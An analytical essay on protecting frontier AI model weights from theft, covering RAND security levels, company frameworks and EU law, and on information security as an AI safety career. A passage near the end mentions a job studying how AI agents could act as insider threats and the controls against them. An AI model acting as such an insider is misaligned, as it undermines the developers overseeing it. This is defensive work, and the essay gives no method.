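The security team shouldn't know what the red team is doing, because the exercise is partly a test of whether the security team would notice an attack. Nevo has heard companies say that their testers always get in but always get caught. He doesn't find this reassuring if the testers earn nothing extra for staying hidden. A company that wants governments or the public to believe the result has to use outside testers.

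A failed break-in is weaker evidence than a successful one, since the next team may be better. At SL4, RAND adds a test from the inside, in which software placed next to the weights keeps trying to send data out.

### Where the companies stand

*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), which Anthropic published when it released Claude Opus 4, describes more than 100 security controls, chiefly against sophisticated attackers who don't work for states. Two people had to authorise access to the weights, and Anthropic limited how fast data could leave its network, much as Nevo had proposed. Its policy didn't cover state-backed attackers or sophisticated insiders, so Anthropic promised somewhat less than SL3.

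Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) uses RAND's levels. It recommends roughly SL2 for models that could give serious help with weapons or cyberattacks, SL3 for ones that could greatly speed up AI research, and SL4 for ones that could automate it. Google adds that whether it follows the framework may depend on whether other developers do something similar. OpenAI ties its security requirements to its own ratings of how dangerous a model could be.

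These documents describe goals and some controls, but an outsider can't tell from them what would happen in a real attack. RAND was also cautious in its July 2026 study on protecting research ideas, writing that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" practices close to the lower levels.

In 2024 RAND called SL5, the top security level, "currently not possible" and expected that companies would need help from national security agencies to reach it. The first revision of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, published in May 2026, sets requirements for AI data centres and takes researchers' productivity into account. Companies now have a written standard to work towards, but they still have to build the security it requires.

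The law requires less. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must give the models and their physical infrastructure an adequate level of cybersecurity. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers that don't comply up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The act doesn't specify which attackers an "adequate" level of security must stop. Under the EU's voluntary code of practice, companies choose which attackers they will defend against, including insiders and non-state outsiders, a standard close to SL3. In California, a 2025 law requires large developers to publish how they protect the weights of unreleased models.

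### The cost of security, and whether to train at all

DasSarma told 80,000 Hours that every added defence makes a system harder to use, and quoted a joke from her field that "the most secure system is the one that you never turn on." She described the buildings where people write secret software for the American government. Guards check everyone who enters, and no code leaves. An AI company that worked this way would need to keep its own copies, inside the building, of all the documentation and software that programmers usually get online, and an attacker might have hidden something in one of those copies.

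RAND's stricter levels have similar drawbacks. At SL4 the security team can veto product decisions, and popular machine learning software would probably fail the required review. The experts disagreed most about measures like these, which slow research and make collaboration harder, and their estimates of the burden varied widely. For a company only months ahead of free models, a large slowdown could do as much damage as a theft.

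Some specialists also think the danger is overstated. Chris Rohlf, a security engineer whom RAND consulted, has argued against "AI security doomerism". A few of the experts RAND interviewed thought that SL3 would be enough against every attacker. The successful state attacks on Google and Microsoft are evidence against this view, but a state might still fail against a much smaller target, such as a few heavily restricted copies of one very large file. Most companies have not yet tried to defend their weights as RAND describes, so it is too early to conclude that they can't.

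In an exchange from episode 197 that 80,000 Hours included in its compilation, Wiblin raised a harder problem with Nick Joseph, who leads model training at Anthropic. Anthropic's responsible scaling policy made more capable models conditional on stronger safety measures. Wiblin expected that companies would be able to train very dangerous models before they could keep them from China or Russia. If the policy then required Anthropic to stop, he said, less careful rivals would carry on, and Anthropic would have to take the risk or become irrelevant.

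Joseph answered that no security eliminates the risk, so a company always has to weigh the risk against productivity. He accepted that Anthropic might find it couldn't train a model at all. The policy deliberately tied the company's commercial success to its safety measures, and he saw this as another way a company can fail. He also expected it to be much easier to persuade others to pause once a model was clearly dangerous. Wiblin concluded that Anthropic couldn't solve the problem alone, and that governments would have to pay for better computer security.

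Joseph's answer is somewhat weaker now because Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026, as The Next Web noted in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). Anthropic can still choose to wait, as it did in November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment (getting models to do what their developers intend). He said no incident had prompted the delay. Six weeks may be enough to finish improvements already under way, but the isolated networks and special hardware that RAND wants for SL5 would take years.

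## The case for information security as an AI safety career

All of these defences need people to build and run them. In February 2018, years before the two interviews, the funder now called Coefficient Giving began looking for a full-time security expert to help the groups it supports, and more than a year later it still hadn't filled the role. Two of its staff, Claire Zabel and Luke Muehlhauser, described the problem on the Effective Altruism Forum in *Information security careers for GCR reduction* (2019; GCR stands for global catastrophic risk).

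Senior specialists had told the funder that security hiring was a seller's market. A good candidate could run a large team at a technology company for a six- or seven-figure salary, while the funder was offering an unusual job with little prestige in the field. The funder also knew too little about security to judge applicants, and it was wary of showing a stranger where its grantees were vulnerable.

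They suggested that people who already worried about catastrophes should consider learning security. They expected states to try to steal from the leading AI projects. A successful theft could put advanced AI in the hands of malicious or careless people, and it could speed up a race that left less time for safety work. They guessed that demand for such specialists was between 3 and 15 people at the time and would probably exceed 25 within ten years, and they thought more than 75 was plausible. They admitted that they had done little research into how people should train. One reader commented that the post had led them to apply for a six-month rotation as a security engineer at Google.

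In 2022, DasSarma told 80,000 Hours that Anthropic could easily take on another four or five people to do infrastructure work like hers, and that it was also hiring security engineers.

Jarrah Bloomfield's career review of information security for 80,000 Hours opens with a phishing email sent to the chairman of Hillary Clinton's 2016 presidential campaign. A campaign aide called the email "legitimate", and later said he had meant to type "illegitimate". Russian hackers got about 60,000 of the chairman's emails. After updating the review, 80,000 Hours placed the field among the highest-impact careers it had studied, and explained the decision in *Why we’re adding information security to our list of priority career paths*.

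The recommendation is narrower now. 80,000 Hours' profile *AI security*, dated June 2026 in the organisation's index, *All our research*, concentrates on AI and is mainly for people who already have security experience. 80,000 Hours says the career may be the best way for people who are well suited to it to have a social impact. It doesn't rank its top careers numerically, but a version of *Top career paths* from shortly before the new profile lists AI security among more than 20 careers and marks six others as key bottlenecks.

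### The argument and its evidence

The case that these writers and guests make rests on four premises:

1. Almost any good outcome from advanced AI requires that nobody steals the weights of the most powerful models.
2. Organisations need more security specialists than they can find.
3. They especially need specialists who care about preventing catastrophes.
4. Someone who trains for this work and doesn't get it still has valuable skills.

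Karnofsky argued for the first in episode 158 of the podcast, in 2023. In nearly all the ways he had imagined the future going well, "no evil person steals the AI weights". In the excerpt 80,000 Hours chose for its compilation, he says this holds whichever danger worries you most, because a thief can retrain the model to do what they want. He thought governments should at least set minimum security requirements for anyone training a frontier model, and arguably treat all AI models as top secret. Security was one of four parts of his plan for AI, along with alignment research, standards and monitoring, and a successful but careful AI company.

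This seems right for models that could do enormous harm. But even if security is necessary, an extra specialist may achieve little, because companies may already have enough specialists or the task may be hopeless.

In its summary of the episode, 80,000 Hours discloses that Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president and co-founded 80,000 Hours' largest funder. Zabel and Muehlhauser worked for the same funder. All three may still have good reasons for their view, but their agreement counts for less than it would if they were independent of one another.

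Some of the evidence for a shortage is testimony. Karnofsky called demand "crazily out ahead of the supply", and in the episode by Rodriguez and Harris, Nevo said that more colleagues are often what people in AI security want most. Employers nearly always want more good applicants, so the funder's long, failed search is better evidence than either remark.

80,000 Hours also cited a US Bureau of Labor Statistics projection that the number of information security analysts would grow by 35% from 2021 to 2031. For 2024 to 2034, the Bureau projects 29% growth, still much faster than the average occupation, and about 16,000 openings a year, many of them to replace people who leave the occupation. These figures cover analysts at every kind of employer, and fast growth doesn't prove a shortage. If anything, high demand for analysts makes it harder for a small safety organisation to hire.

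Numbers from within the field are more useful. In March 2025, 91 of the 825 posts on 80,000 Hours' job board, or 11%, were in information security. *The AI Infrastructure Security Shortlist*, a quick survey by Abbey Chaver of Coefficient Giving, estimated that about 120 people had done significant work on five neglected problems, one of which is protecting weights. Many did this work part-time, so it amounted to perhaps 40 to 60 full-time jobs. Chaver considers the security of critical infrastructure a lower priority because 150 to 200 people were working on it. These counts suggest that demand passed 25 specialists well before the 2019 forecast's ten years were up, though they don't measure quite the same thing as the forecast.

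Most of that demand is for experienced people. Chaver's list of scarce skills begins with mid-career engineers from AI companies, the largest cloud providers and national security. 80,000 Hours says the field has far more junior people than senior ones. A beginner who reads about the shortage could easily overestimate how many employers would hire them.

The premise about motivation is the most disputed. Bloomfield argues that standard security advice is meant for companies that want to make profits and satisfy regulators, so someone who understands an unusual mission can do better. A reader on the forum found this surprising, because they thought an organisation could hire ordinary professionals and explain its concerns. A reply described a company that had explained its altruistic aims to its contractors, who still wrote a policy telling staff not to be the reason the company lost a sale.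 The reader concluded that the field might need a few advisers who could brief contractors, rather than many new specialists.

That may well be true for small charities. But someone at an AI company has to decide whether to defend against states at all, and according to the same reply, many security professionals explicitly don't try to. Motivated staff could make a real difference to that decision. The usual insider controls would still need to apply to them, because a recruiter can exploit strong convictions.

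The skills' value outside AI safety is easier to show. The median annual pay for American information security analysts was $124,910 in May 2024, and 80,000 Hours concludes that the path has "limited personal downsides". This is a good reason for someone to feel safe trying it, but it doesn't show that the world benefits if they end up working for a bank instead.

### The work and the ways into it

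DasSarma took an indirect route. Her parents are microbiologists, and at 12 she was helping them study the genes of salt-loving microbes. She studied information systems and classics at university, ran computer systems for researchers and worked at several start-ups. She also wrote a program that alerts moderators on the chat service Discord when a conversation is getting heated. She began it to flirt with a friend who ran a Discord server, and the two later got engaged and founded Hofvarpnir together. The program used machine learning models running on computers around the world, and she thinks this experience helps her at Anthropic. She got the job after a friend heard that the company needed help with infrastructure.

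She told 80,000 Hours that degrees often prepare people poorly for such work. Her main advice was to build an online service and launch it publicly, because real users do things that no tester thinks of. She recommended practising attacks in Capture the Flag, a game in which players break into systems set up for the purpose. Breaking into other people's websites for practice is a crime, even if it does no damage.

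She also said a security engineer has to think like someone who ignores the rules. A lot of security is like a very tall fence post in a desert, which an attacker walks around.

Bloomfield describes a more conventional start, through a computing degree or a job in IT support. He recommends working with experienced colleagues for the first few years, since small organisations with important missions often can't train people. Much of the work is persuasion, because security staff keep asking others to work in less convenient ways.

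Nevo divided the jobs into technical and policy roles. Technical staff at AI companies, other research organisations and government agencies develop secure systems and test what AI models can do in cyberattacks. Policy staff need to understand security well enough to propose sensible rules, and Nevo called the lack of such people a key bottleneck. Chaver sees another gap between the two groups. Organisations such as RAND propose solutions, but few people outside the AI companies turn them into something a company can use. This work includes drafting standards, and a 2026 vacancy for a *Standards Researcher*, listed on the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board, offered $140,000 to $200,000 for drafting security standards for withstanding attacks by states.

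80,000 Hours now tells experienced security professionals to apply immediately, because they can learn what they need about AI more easily than an AI researcher can learn security. Those who want preparation can take short courses, such as a seven-day one in Las Vegas that the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's *AI Security Bootcamp* page advertised in 2026. 80,000 Hours suggests that beginners quickly become expert in one narrow subfield. Both groups should expect little feedback, since their colleagues may know less about security than they do. Some of what they build may never get much use.

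Some people can help without switching to information security. The forum post *We need non cybersecurity people too* argues that organisations also need specialists in software and IT infrastructure.

### Whether companies should train such models at all

When DasSarma agreed that nobody could reliably stop a well-funded attacker, Wiblin asked whether companies should avoid training models whose theft would be disastrous. She accepted that the risk of theft was a reason not to train them, but she expected people to build them anyway because their abilities are so attractive. She therefore wanted tools that could detect a theft in progress and keep a model contained for longer.

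Karnofsky was less receptive to the idea, saying that not training "doesn't seem like much of a plan" unless everyone in the world agreed to it forever. Wiblin then suggested that a huge effort might raise the cost of stealing a model to a billion dollars, which China could easily afford, so the effort would only give false comfort. Karnofsky replied that people often botch difficult operations, and that a few failures might delay a theft by enough months to matter. He added that a state that risks getting caught is in a different position from one that doesn't, especially if other countries would punish the theft. He also thought that people would be less comfortable than they are now if a large number of experts said a model wasn't safe.

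This last reply assumes that the experts can speak openly. Wiblin said in the same conversation that he had been trying to get security staff from AI companies onto the show, but that they only wanted to reveal so much. A company could employ many worried experts without the public hearing about it.

Karnofsky also treated a refusal to train as all or nothing. States could agree to limits that last some years or apply only to the largest training runs, but they would have trouble trusting each other without better security. 80,000 Hours points out that the parties to such a treaty need to know where advanced chips are and what others are training on them. Someone who agrees with Wiblin's objection therefore still has a reason to enter the field, although they might prefer to work on checking compliance.

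### Whether security helps companies build more capable AI

A listener asked DasSarma whether the typical engineer doing non-safety work at OpenAI or DeepMind makes an AI catastrophe more or less likely. Security staff at such a company face a similar question, because they also help it succeed.

DasSarma guessed that the engineers make a catastrophe less likely. In her view, they keep advanced AI within a few organisations that can cooperate, and if everyone who cared about safety refused to work at those organisations, only people who wanted to push ahead would be left. She considered her work "at worst" harm reduction even if nobody can make today's kind of AI safe, because it would give people working on other designs more time.

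She didn't explain where the extra time would come from. Part of her job was to get more computation out of Anthropic's machines, which seems to leave less time. Her hope for a small group of cooperating developers is also less realistic now that open-weight models are only months behind the leading ones.

Security is easier to justify than the rest of her job, because it keeps a model away from people who might be less careful with it. But it can still speed a company up if the company has promised not to train more capable models until its security improves. The security team brings the next model closer if the company would otherwise wait, but mostly makes the same model harder to steal if the company would relax its promise and carry on. Relaxing the promise looks more likely than it did in 2022, now that Anthropic has dropped its unilateral commitments to pause.

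### Employers that don't value security

Bloomfield concedes that a security job can achieve little, even at an organisation doing important work. Many organisations have a security team mainly to comply with regulations and standards, which often results in "security theatre". He says it isn't uncommon for professionals to realise that they have hardly made their employer any safer.

AI companies have a stronger motive than most to prevent theft, since their weights are worth so much. But a theft could also do harm that doesn't threaten the company's survival, and the company has less reason to guard against that. In the forum discussion of Bloomfield's review, one person described asking the head of security at a large technology company about the damage to the world if a powerful model leaked. One suggestion was that AI companies should buy insurance, which would protect their finances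 but wouldn't help anyone the thief harmed.

Choosing an employer therefore matters at least as much as choosing a career. DasSarma suggested judging AI organisations by what they publish and by talking to people who work there. An applicant could also ask whether the security team has ever delayed a release.

### Whether security concentrates power

Chaver says one reasonable argument against working in the field is that better security may increase the risk of concentrated power or of a preemptive strike. A country that couldn't match or steal a rival's AI might attack while it still could.

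Chaver gives the point only a line, but remarks by the field's own advocates help develop it. Karnofsky said that even a world of capable AIs doing exactly what humans want would be "very scary", because whoever led the way could gain a great deal of power and might have terrible values. Yet he also wanted people with good values to control the more powerful systems and use them to enforce law and order. DasSarma liked that a company offering its model only through an API acts as a gatekeeper and can impose values on users. Anyone who distrusts the companies will see both of these arrangements as dangerous.

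Theft would be a poor remedy, though, because a stolen model normally goes to an intelligence service or a gang, and the public gains nothing. A company with good security can still publish its weights.

80,000 Hours accepts that whoever controls a secure and obedient AI could use it to seize power. It proposes more outside checks, such as third-party monitoring of large training runs. Monitoring could restrain the companies, but it is a different job from guarding their weights and won't result from it. Governments can also step in. According to 80,000 Hours, the US government made Anthropic disable a public version of Mythos in 2026, a few days after its release. So a government can still restrain a company whose weights are well protected, but people who worry about concentrated power may not want governments to have that control either.

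### Whether AI will do the work instead

AI models can now find and exploit software flaws faster than experts, so a student might reasonably wonder whether security is still worth learning. The fall in projected job growth from 35% to 29% doesn't answer that question, because the projections cover different decades and start from different numbers of jobs.

In its June 2026 profile, published after Mythos appeared, 80,000 Hours still says the field is short of people "across the board", with the greatest need in infrastructure security, hardware and the verification of agreements. AI also creates security work. A 2026 OpenAI vacancy, listed on the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board as *Security Researcher, Agentic AI Threats*, is for someone to work out how AI agents could act as insider threats and to design controls that take a long time to develop.

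Job vacancies show only what employers want now. People will probably still be deciding which attackers to plan for, persuading reluctant colleagues, and inspecting buildings and hardware after they stop searching code for bugs. But many beginners learn the trade by doing routine technical tasks.

An experienced engineer can move into AI security within months and risks little by trying, but a student who needs several years of training has to guess what work people will still be doing by then. The claim that security skills will stay valuable elsewhere is also weakest for the student, because AI that can do the work at Anthropic can probably do it at a bank too.
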